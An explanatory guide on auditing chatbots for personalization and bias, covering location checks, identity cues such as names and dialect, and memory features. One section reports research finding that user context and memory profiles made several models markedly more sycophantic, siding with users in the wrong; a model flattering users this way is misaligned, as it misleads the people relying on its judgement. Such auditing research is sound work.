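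The auditor also has to decide what counts as the user's language, since a person in Berlin may write in English but have a browser and menus in German. The comparison is clearest if only the language of the questions changes and the browser and menus stay in English. Two independent translations of each question would show whether the result depends on the wording.

The computer's time zone should match the VPN's city, because a mismatch could reveal that a VPN is in use. Each city should also have several IP addresses, preferably from more than one provider.

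Further comparisons can show how location affects the answer. Repeating the audit with web search switched off would test whether the effect depends on localized search. With Claude, an auditor can make a closer comparison by keeping the same IP address and switching off only the use of location for product features. With OpenAI's API, the auditor can change the city given to the search tool while sending every request from one machine.

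### Which location did the chatbot use?

A VPN in Berlin does not guarantee that the chatbot places the user there. OpenAI warns that a VPN may affect the location it infers, and that a saved memory can also influence search results. Search auditors had the same problem when Google treated servers in Virginia as if they were in Britain.

Lipphardt and colleagues checked their VPN addresses in IPinfo, a commercial database of IP locations, but OpenAI or Google may place the same addresses elsewhere. The blocking messages are better evidence, because a company that refuses a request from Iran has presumably located the address in a blocked country. There was no such confirmation for India or Brazil, because all the models were available there.

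Asking the chatbot "What country am I in?" is a quick check, and it exposed the American default in OpenAI's search tool. But the answer may be a guess based on the language of the question, or something the chatbot found online. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison discussed a case in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user their IP address and cited websites that show a visitor's address. Those sites would have shown the address of OpenAI's data center, not the user's.

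A more reliable check is to ask a question whose answer has to depend on location, such as "What's the weather?" or a request for nearby restaurants. An account meant to appear in Berlin fails the check if it gets restaurants in Frankfurt. The auditor should ask these questions before and after the main ones, in separate chats with memory off so that the city's name does not enter the conversations under test. OpenAI's API can also return the full list of web pages the model consulted and usually the search queries it used, which may include a city's name.

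Passing the restaurant check shows that the location reached the search tool, but the model may not receive the location when it answers a tax question without searching. If users in Berlin and Chicago get the same tax answers, the auditor can conclude that location made no detectable difference for these users, but not that the model received the location and didn't use it.

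## Do chatbot answers depend on who the user seems to be?

A chatbot gets a user's location mainly from the IP address, but it gets age, race and gender mainly from words. Auditors have signaled identity in several ways, and their results depend heavily on which they used. Swapping the user's name has very little effect in recent models, but changing the user's dialect can have a much larger one. For example, one shopping chatbot failed to answer most product questions that left out the word "is".

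### What changes along with the identity

A search auditor can change the gender in an account's profile without changing the query. On a chatbot, the gender signal usually becomes part of the text the model reads, so other things change too.

| How identity reaches the chatbot | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "I'm 65" | What the question reasonably asks for |
| Name | "My name is Lakisha" | Apparent social class, age and religion |
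| Dialect | "This jacket machine washable?" | Grammar, and often formality |
| Filled-in profile | A personal description saved in the settings | The company's own instructions about using the profile |
| Earlier conversation | A chat about church or video games | Topic, length and tone |

If someone asks how to invest $50,000 and adds "I'm 65," a good adviser would consider that they may need the money soon, so a different answer is not evidence of bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions for which race and gender should not matter. The questions were about whether a symptom needs a doctor, what salary to request, and whether an employer or landlord is breaking the law.

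Using many names for each group averages out the quirks of individual names, but it does not remove a consistent difference between the groups in the social class their names suggest.

Rewriting a message in another dialect can introduce differences unrelated to dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a set of tweets in African American English that earlier auditors had used, each paired with a version in standard American English. The workers who wrote the standard versions were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. They also deleted swear words they were supposed to keep, and in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. If a model responds badly to swearing, an auditor using these tweets could mistake that for a response to dialect.

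The company puts a user's saved profile inside its own text before passing it to the model. In 2024, OpenAI told the model in this text that the profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request directly related to it. An auditor who types the same facts into the question bypasses this instruction. Personal details also had a stronger effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026).

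The model may also miss the signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to guess the user's race from the prompts in their audit, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the prompt was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99% | 99% |
| Name (depending on the list of names) | 5–11% | 9–36% |
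| Dialect | 15% | 10% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

An audit that finds no effect of names may therefore have used a signal that the model rarely associates with race. But a signal can change an answer even when the model infers nothing about the user. The wording alone seems to have changed the answers of the third model, OLMo 2, which never predicted "Black" from dialect. Dialect still changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

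### OpenAI's audit of its users' names

The largest audit of how users' names affect chatbot answers came from inside OpenAI. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied six of the company's models using messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to, say, a job applicant whose résumé an employer asks it to assess.

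The team started with the opening messages of chats by paying users, written between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. It removed personal information and used only chats it had permission to analyze. Another model sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, which left 1.1 million different prompts. The models being tested then wrote a new answer to each prompt as if the user had a typically female name, and another as if the user had a typically male one. Other comparisons covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and White names. The team used only opening messages because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

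The models received the names in the same ways ChatGPT did, either through a saved memory, such as "User's name is Ashley", or through custom instructions, a setting in which users describe themselves. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time.

GPT-4o classified each pair of answers by whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The team hid which answer belonged to which name. In an earlier version that revealed this, GPT-4o had classified almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again after the team swapped the labels.

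Random variation can also produce an apparent stereotype. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks education for women with probability p₁ and for men with probability p₂. A pair then matches the stereotype if the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and reverses it if they get the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate:

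p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₂

If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of pairs match the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the score is zero. If they are 60% and 50%, 30% of pairs match the stereotype and 20% reverse it, so the score is 10 percentage points, which is the true gap between the probabilities. The overlap scores from search audits would give the square of that gap, 0.01.

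On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. But most requests leave little room for a stereotype, and the rate was highest for open-ended tasks. It exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, for a story, but stayed below 1% on every task for the other models. The rate was about twice as high when names were saved in memory as when they were in custom instructions. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender.

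The team found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers, including accuracy and clarity, but it did find small differences in style. GPT-4o rated the answer given to the female name as having simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

The gender results are the most reliable because GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with human judges' average ratings. The correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, so the low rates for race are weaker evidence. The quality ratings came from one OpenAI model grading another.

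### What an outsider could not repeat

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private chats, and they could not have tested versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Eloundou and colleagues found that these earlier versions had roughly 3 to 12 times as much gender bias as the later ones, across the four models and the tasks they compared.

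Outsiders would also struggle to collect enough answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net stereotype rate of 0.1%, assuming few reverse stereotypes, an auditor would need roughly 9,500 pairs of answers. Collecting the 19,000 answers through the chat window would take 16 days at 50 questions an hour, the limit that Wang and colleagues set themselves. An outsider could more realistically look for larger effects in open-ended tasks such as writing stories.

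Outsiders can reproduce part of the method. Two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, contain real opening messages. Eloundou and colleagues published the text that surrounds custom instructions so that others could imitate the feature through the API, but they could not offer an exact imitation of memory. Wang and colleagues found that copying a system prompt does not make the API match the chat window, which is another reason to confirm any result in ChatGPT itself.

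Later studies have also found little effect of names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. The names belonged to the applicants and patients, not to the user. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 through the API and also found that its average advice was usually nearly the same for users with Black-sounding and White-sounding names.

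### An Amazon chatbot and a missing "is"

Name swaps cannot detect bias against the way people write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, for this bias. They typed every question by hand into Amazon's mobile app, so they tested the product customers used, including its access to product pages.

The questions came from examples Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. Software rewrote them in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, following rules linguists had documented. The team also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors, for 720 prompts in total. It used a new account and cleared the chat history after each prompt. It sent each prompt only once, because Rufus had consistently given the same answer to a repeated prompt.

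Harvey and colleagues marked an answer as incorrect if it was false or, for a question about a particular product, if it did not point to the relevant text on the product's page. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. Typing errors made the gap larger.

Much of the problem came from the omission of forms of "to be", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. For example, "Is this jacket machine washable?" becomes "This jacket machine washable?".

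| Questions about a particular product | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| With "is" or a similar verb | 6 of 108 (6%) |
| Without the verb | 25 of 36 (69%) |

Without the verb, Rufus tended to search for other products instead of answering. These 144 prompts are variants of a few questions, so the percentages are less precise than they look, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Rufus may have treated the shorter sentence as a set of search terms, without connecting it to any group of people. An auditor could test this with "jacket machine washable", shorthand that any hurried shopper might type. If Rufus failed on that too, the cause would be the missing verb rather than the dialect. Speakers of African American English would still get worse service, because their grammar omits the verb more often.

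The rewritten prompts limit what the audit can show. Harvey and colleagues describe their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it, since no speaker wrote the questions. The software also changed the prompts much more for some dialects than for others. Many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals, so the lack of a significant effect for that dialect is weak evidence that there is no bias against it.

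To see whether a faster method would work, the team built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt found online. The copy and the real chatbot agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, for example by asking for clarification. Agreement can be this high by chance if both chatbots rarely express uncertainty. Two unrelated chatbots that each do so in 5% of answers would agree 90.5% of the time. The copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the team could not use it to check for incorrect answers, where the largest problem appeared.

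### When an earlier conversation suggests the identity

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether the way people converse affects the facts and advice they receive. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots from PRISM, a public collection that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They asked the same set of new questions after each conversation, as if each were the user's next question. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries.

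The team tested Llama 3 and Qwen3, two models that anyone can download, rather than a chat product. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. The models were more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention and recommended lower salaries for non-White users than for White users. Answers to factual political questions leaned more conservative for older users.

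The design could detect very small differences. Kearney and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" rather than recording which one it answered. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect. A significant difference on half of the questions therefore does not mean that half of the answers changed.

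In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three other downloadable models, added a second collection of conversations, and recorded the models' actual answers. Group differences were often still statistically significant, but they were small.

| Comparison | Recommended salary | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical significant gap between the two most different groups | $342 | 0.7 to 2.2 points |
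| Largest gap between groups | $883 | 4.9 points |
| Largest gap between individual conversations | $20,000 | 50 points |

The subject of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's identity did. For Qwen 3.6, for example, the main predictors of the recommended salary were whether the user had been discussing a job search or travel. The models also seemed to have little information about who the user was. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed seven user characteristics from each conversation. For five of them, it did no better than always guessing the most common group.

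If some groups discuss travel more often than others, they can receive different salary advice even though the model has not identified anyone's group. Separating the effect of a puppet's declared age from that of its behavior poses the same difficulty. Users do receive different advice, but hiding their race from the model would not remove the difference. To measure the effect of identity alone, an auditor has to compare people who discussed the same subjects.

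### When two signals point in opposite directions

Tonneau and colleagues compared the signals directly. They took 501 of the questions Kearney and colleagues collected, expanded them into thousands of variants, and signaled race or gender by name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit statement. This produced 14.8 million prompts for three models.

Which group appeared to do better often depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one signal showed an advantage for Black users while another showed an advantage for White users, and the difference between the two signals was statistically clear. The same was true of men and women. For race, 32% of individual results disagreed with the direction that most signals showed for the same combination, so an auditor who used only one signal would have had about a one-in-three chance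 of reporting the wrong direction relative to the majority.

The gaps were mostly small. Even in OLMo 2, the model with the largest dialect effects, rates or salaries for the Black-associated dialect differed from those for standard English by at most 8%. When a gap is close to zero, a small influence from something other than identity can reverse it.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* found a similar reversal. Models often scored higher for Black personas than for White ones when an earlier conversation conveyed race, but on two of the test sets they scored higher for White personas when the prompt stated race outright.

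Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each signal changed the answers compared with those to an unmarked prompt. Black and White versions of the same type of signal, such as a name or a conversation, changed the answers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98. Different types of signal for the same race had a correlation of only 0.66. The type of signal therefore mattered more than the race it suggested.

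Random variation in the unmarked answers may exaggerate this pattern, because all the shifts are measured from those same answers and the variation makes the shifts look alike. The result also suggests the simpler explanation that adding any personal information changes the answer. Names and explicit statements both appeared in a bracketed line that began with the word "MEMORY", while the unmarked prompt had no such line. A line saying that the user owns a bicycle might have changed the answers just as much.

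### Four versions of one question

To separate the effect of identity from the effect of adding a detail, an auditor needs a version with an irrelevant detail. Suppose the question is "My landlord in Boston has kept my deposit. What can I do?" The auditor sends four versions, each many times and always in a new chat with memory off. A lawyer has written an answer key, and the auditor counts the answers that are correct and complete. These are invented results:

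| Opening sentence | Correct and complete answers |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| "I'm a cyclist." | 76% |
| "I'm a man." | 77% |
| "I'm a woman." | 68% |

Mentioning cycling lowers the result by 8 points compared with the plain question, perhaps because the chatbot uses part of its answer to address the personal detail. The man's result is almost the same as the cyclist's, so his 7-point drop has nothing to do with being a man. The woman's result is 16 points below the plain question's but 8 below the cyclist's, so the auditor should attribute only those 8 points to gender. Without the cyclist for comparison, the auditor might report that the chatbot serves women 16 points worse and men 7 points worse.

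Comparing only the man and the woman would reveal the 9-point gap but not which group gets unusual treatment. The cyclist version, which adds an irrelevant detail, provides a baseline. If the cyclist had scored 68%, the gap would have been the same, but the chatbot would have been giving men unusually good answers. Distinguishing 77% from 68% takes about 380 independent answers for each version.

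The version with the irrelevant detail serves as a control twin for changes in wording, and published audits have begun to use such controls. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the control word "standing" at the same point in otherwise identical texts and measured how five models' scores changed on a selection task.

| Inserted word | Change in score | Change after subtracting the effect of "standing" |
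|---|---|---|
| "standing" | −0.008 | |
| "White" | +0.025 | +0.033 |
| "Black" | +0.102 | +0.110 |

The neutral word had almost no effect, so inserting a word does not by itself explain the change for "Black". The control may matter more in longer texts. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the differences between groups were much smaller than the difference between having an earlier conversation and having none.

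Details that reveal nothing about a user's identity are hard to find. Vohra and Ravikiran used hobbies as an irrelevant detail, but *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used hobbies, along with food and cultural references, to hint at race, gender and age. "I'm a cyclist" may suggest a young man with a good income. Using several unrelated details, such as cycling, left-handedness and living on the third floor, makes the comparison depend less on what any one of them implies. If the results for those three differ by 4 points, an auditor should not treat a 4-point gap between men and women as strong evidence that gender affects the answers.

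When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under names suggesting four races, it always ranked them equally. The models also gave equal ranks when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race. Without this comparison, the ties could have been misread as a sign that the model had detected a test for racism and suppressed its preferences.

When the team asked the models what the request had been for, the models described even the hobby version as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Putting near-identical applications side by side makes the purpose obvious. A sock-puppet audit avoids this by sending each version in a separate chat, though an oddly placed "I'm a woman" could still reveal the test.

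### Useful tailoring or worse service?

Some differences in the answers users get are welcome. Eloundou and colleagues mention that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, which one user might find helpful and another insulting. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context, which is a problem for systems used in so many contexts. An auditor can still test whether swapping answers between users would leave them better or worse off.

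Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. Financial advisers rate each answer out of ten without knowing who received it. They rate it once as advice for someone aged 30 and once as advice for someone aged 65. Two possible outcomes would look like this:

| Outcome | Answer given to | Rating as advice for age 30 | Rating as advice for age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
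| Useful tailoring | 30-year-old | 8 | 5 |
| | 65-year-old | 5 | 8 |
| Unequal quality | 30-year-old | 8 | 7 |
| | 65-year-old | 5 | 4 |

Tailoring is useful when each user gets the answer that suits them better, whereas quality is unequal when the younger user's answer would have been better for both. Both can happen at once. If each user got the more suitable answer but the older user's scored only 6 as advice for a 65-year-old, the chatbot would be tailoring its advice and still serving older people less well.

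The test is easier to interpret when a question has one right answer. Whether a jacket is machine washable does not depend on the shopper's dialect, so differences in Rufus's errors between dialects meant that some shoppers got worse answers. The medical results are harder to interpret because Kearney and colleagues compared the advice users got without checking whether it was right. Telling Black users more often to see a doctor could mean better care or unnecessary visits. A doctor would need to judge which symptoms needed attention to determine which it was.

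## Do past conversations change chatbot answers?

Kearney and colleagues placed an old conversation directly before each new question. Chatbot products now do something similar automatically, by storing information from past conversations and adding it to later ones. There is good evidence that such information can change a model's answers. In one experiment, it made a model 45 percentage points more likely to side with the user. But that experiment accessed models through their APIs and used memories the researchers had built. The evidence about the memory features in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude is much weaker.

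### How an old conversation reaches a new answer

A language model retains nothing between requests. If an answer reflects something the user typed last month, the product must have put that information into the text the model read.

Within one chat, the product sends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. Across chats, it can add the user's custom instructions and saved memories, which are short notes that the chatbot often writes without being asked. The product can also search old chats for relevant passages, and some products read the user's email, files or search history.

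The three companies combine these sources differently. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, and a Google help page about connected apps.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Automatic or on request | Facts and instructions the user adds or asks Gemini to remember | Automatic or on request, sorted by topic |
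| Past chats | Yes | Yes | Yes, with search on paid plans |
| Other products | Files and connected apps such as Gmail | With permission, Search, Maps, YouTube, Gmail and Photos | Tasks in Claude Cowork |
| Off switches | Memory as a whole or, on some accounts, saved memories and past chats separately | Saved information, each connected app, or all personalization in one chat | Memory and the search of past chats, separately |

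Memory settings do not always work as an auditor might expect. When a ChatGPT user turns Memory off, old chats stay in the account, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns Memory back on. Claude's memory never includes conversations held while it was paused. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, regardless of memory settings.

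Details that ChatGPT remembers about a user, such as their city or diet, can affect the wording of its web searches. Two users may therefore get different answers because the chatbot read different web pages.

The features also vary between accounts. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that US adults with a Google AI plan were getting a page where they could see and edit what Gemini remembered. The page also worked on a free account outside the US. An auditor should check the settings on every account instead of relying on the company's description.

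### Who writes the memories?

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by 80 people, who had obtained their data under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of these memories, and ChatGPT had created the rest without a request. The team identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so it may have missed some that users phrased differently. Garimella's larger analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, also found few requests, with signs of one for just 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users.

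Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories were based directly on what the user had written, so an auditor can't assume that a memory will contain only what the puppet typed. The auditor also can't predict when a memory will appear. Fifteen of the 80 people had no memories in the data. Even in the conversations that did produce memories, which contained 22,971 user messages, only about one message in 11 led to a memory.

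*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) used sock puppets to test how much chatbots store. The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal details each, including jobs, diets and illnesses. In June and July 2026, puppets on free accounts mentioned these details in ordinary chats, without asking the chatbot to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chats, kept the saved memories, and checked which details the chatbot still had. In a final test, they deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

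| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details stored without a request | 81% | 34% | 31% |
| Details visible in the memory settings | 40% | None | 25% |
| Direct questions that still revealed a detail after full deletion | 27% | 0% | 0.6% |

The team chose unusual details, which made lucky guesses less likely. Because they used only two invented people, the exact percentages could easily differ for others. But ChatGPT stored much more than it displayed, so an auditor cannot confirm a planted history just by reading the settings page. The team learned far more by asking specific questions, such as whether the chatbot remembered the user's age.

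### Planting a history

An auditor who plants a history through conversation does not control what the chatbot stores, which weakens the test. Suppose 60% of accounts store the remark that the user is 65, and storing it makes the chatbot 10 percentage points more likely to refuse to recommend a fund. The average effect across all accounts is only 6 points.

It is safer to compare all the accounts by the history the auditor gave them, and to report separately how many appeared to have stored the remark. Dropping the accounts that seem not to have stored it is a poor solution, because the check for stored memories may miss some, and the accounts that pass may differ in other ways, such as which version of the product they run.

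The auditor can also write the memory directly. Claude users can edit what it has stored or import memories from another chatbot, and ChatGPT users can ask it to remember a sentence. This makes the accounts more alike, but it tests only how the chatbot uses a memory it has been given. To find out how the chatbot answers someone who has talked to it in a certain way, the auditor still has to plant a conversation.

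Political and medical histories are harder to plant on Claude, which by default does not store topics such as politics, health, race, religion or gender identity. If two Claude accounts with opposite political histories get the same answers, the reason may be that Claude stored neither history. Users can turn on storage of sensitive topics, but the setting applies only to later conversations, so an auditor has to change it before planting a history.

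### A Republican, a Democrat and eight questions

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether stored political views affect ChatGPT's answers on other subjects. They wrote four statements for a Republican persona and four opposing ones for a Democratic persona, covering abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programs. None named a party. The researchers gave each persona to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) once through custom instructions and once through memory. In new chats, they asked eight questions, such as how to improve the world, and compared the answers with those from an account with no persona.

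The researchers had difficulty getting ChatGPT to store memories, even when they repeated the statements up to ten times. For the Democratic persona, ChatGPT stored a memory after eight messages discussing abortion, then stored the persona's support for diversity programs after a single sentence. The Republican persona argued against diversity programs in 20 messages, but ChatGPT stored that view only after the researchers typed "Remember that I oppose DEI programs." As a result, the two accounts differed in the length and tone of their past conversations as well as in their politics.

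Many of the answers seemed to fit the personas. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested securing borders and supporting church programs with the Republican custom instructions, and climate action and better education for girls with the Democratic ones. The Republican statements had not mentioned immigration or religion, so ChatGPT appears to have associated them with a wider set of views. Answers about the effects of climate change hardly differed, and the choice of news stories showed no relationship to the personas.

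The study had almost no control for random variation. Each version of a persona got one answer to most questions, and two to the questions about news and science. The two sets of news stories were mostly different even when the same account asked both times. Without several neutral accounts, or at least repeated answers from one, nobody can tell how often border security would have appeared by chance.

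Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers shared, using the Jaccard index:

| Answers compared | Average Jaccard |
|---|---|
| Democratic custom instructions and no persona | 0.32 |
| Democratic custom instructions and Democratic memory | 0.30 |
| Republican memory and Democratic memory | 0.24 |
| Republican memory and Republican custom instructions | 0.23 |

The researchers took the similarity between the neutral and Democratic answers as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. But the two sets of Republican answers were no more alike than the Republican and Democratic answers were, so these similarity scores are a poor measure of political leaning.

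Formatting may have affected the results. The Republican memory account sometimes got short paragraphs when other accounts got lists with headings, and the researchers suspected that ChatGPT was introducing a new style on some accounts before others. The accounts were also a confound. The neutral answers and both sets of custom-instruction answers came from one account, but each memory persona had its own, so anything unusual about the Republican memory account would look like an effect of Republican memories.

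### Two weeks of real conversations

*Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that memory makes chatbots more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The experiment behind this claim is from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 US students used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, about coursework, health, money and many other subjects. The experiment did not test any company's memory feature.

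The team then used these conversations to test five models through their APIs. They adapted ten stories from AITA, the Reddit forum that Wang and colleagues also used. In all ten, the forum's readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as agreeable if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample of 300 its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

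Every model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Agreeable answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
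| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Four of the five models became more agreeable with at least one kind of user context. The exception, GPT 5.1, was the newest of the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the problem may be smaller in current models than in the table.

Much of the effect of the conversations had nothing to do with the user. Jain and colleagues also gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, which contained no personal information. These raised agreement by 9 points on Gemini, 15 on Llama and 5 on GPT 4.1 Mini. Subtracting this effect leaves only 3 of the 12 points on Gemini. The Llama figures are less reliable because that model produced nonsense with many of the long contexts, so the team excluded 55% of the unrelated ones and 38% of the real ones.

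The memory profiles had the largest effects, but the team ran no such control for them. It added the profiles with a prompt that told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the user's conversations. Giving the model another student's profile with the same instruction would have shown how much of the 45 points depended on who the user was.

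The figures may also be less precise than they look. The team's regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so each figure in the last two columns strictly applies only to participants who were neither men nor liberals, a group of eight out of 38. The differences between groups were not significant, so the average effect across all participants may well be similar.

In a second test, participants rated how closely short explanations of political topics matched their views. The same model wrote two versions of each explanation, one with access to the participant's conversations and one without. On average, the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. They made a significant difference, of a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model could infer the participant's politics accurately.

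Participants rated the versions written with and without context differently in 48% of cases. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation, because nobody rated two versions that were both written without context. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that no study had yet directly tested how personalization affects the news and sources that chatbots present.

### Waiting does not clear a memory

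On Google Search, the effect of an earlier query disappeared after about ten minutes, so auditors could avoid it by waiting. Starting a new chat with a chatbot removes the old chat's messages from the text the model reads, but a saved memory carries over to new chats and can last for months.

Deleting the memory does not reliably solve the problem either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, only for it to reappear in the next reply. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the city could still be inferred from the remaining replies. These are individual cases, but Jarin and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale when ChatGPT revealed planted details after they had deleted the chats and memories. An auditor who needs an account without a history should open a new one.

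Another problem is that the chatbot may remember the test questions too. Suppose a puppet asks which funds suit a retirement account, and ChatGPT stores the note "User is planning for retirement". ChatGPT may then answer later questions about money as if the user were close to retiring, whatever age the auditor gave the puppet. If ChatGPT stores this note for one puppet but not for its twin, the two accounts are no longer identical.

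Dash and colleagues found one memory for every 11 messages, a rate that would add nearly two memories over 20 questions. That rate comes only from conversations that produced at least one memory, so it may be too high for an average chat. Still, an auditor who asks hundreds of questions from the same account also gives that account a new history.

Some chat modes avoid this by using existing memories without adding new ones. The table draws on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and help pages from Google and Anthropic.

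| Kind of chat | Uses existing memories | Can add new ones |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, regular chat with Memory on | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, personalized temporary chat | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT, unpersonalized temporary chat | No | No |
| Gemini, personalization off for one chat | No | Yes |
| Claude, incognito chat | No | No |

ChatGPT's personalized temporary chats are the most useful for testing memory, because a puppet can ask many questions without changing its history. Claude's incognito chats neither use nor change the stored memory, so they can serve only as a control. Turning off personalization for one Gemini chat is the least useful, because Gemini may save the test question and use it to personalize other chats.

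### Two histories, with memory on or off

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ChatGPT's memory of a user's age changes its investment advice. The experiment could work like this:

1. The auditor writes two histories of ten everyday chats, such as planning a trip and drafting an email. Both have the same tasks and similar wording, but the user mentions being 30 in one and 65 in the other.
2. The auditor opens new accounts and randomly assigns a history to each. All the accounts have the same display name, because ChatGPT may use the account name when it refers to past chats.
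3. Every account holds its ten chats over the same few days, with memory on. The auditor then turns memory off in a randomly chosen half of the accounts with each history.
4. Each account asks one set of 20 investment questions, in random order and in a new chat every time. No question mentions age, and all the accounts run at the same time.
5. Only afterward does the auditor ask what ChatGPT remembers. The auditor uses new accounts for any further questions.

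Accounts with the same history and memory setting are twins. Asking the 20 questions in random order helps to detect whether earlier questions affect later answers. If answers differ between the two histories much more in the second half of each session than in the first, the test questions may be contributing to the difference.

The auditor counts how often ChatGPT refuses to name a fund. These are invented results:

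| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| History of a 30-year-old | 10% | 11% |
| History of a 65-year-old | 24% | 15% |
| Difference | 14 points | 4 points |

With memory on, the 65-year-old's history raises the refusal rate by 14 points. A 4-point difference remains when memory is off, so only 10 of the 14 points depend on the memory setting.

Those 4 points may be noise, which the auditor can check by comparing them with the differences between twins. If they are too large to be noise, something other than the Memory setting is separating the two groups. ChatGPT might still be using the old chats in a way the switch does not control, though OpenAI's exception for high-risk situations would not normally explain different answers about funds. The auditor might also have made a mistake, such as connecting the two groups from different cities.

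To narrow this down, the auditor could delete the ten chats in some of the accounts that have memory off. If the difference disappears in those accounts but persists in the rest, ChatGPT was probably still using the chats. The auditor could also keep memory off from the start in another group, to test whether a memory saved during the planting stage still affected answers after memory was turned off.

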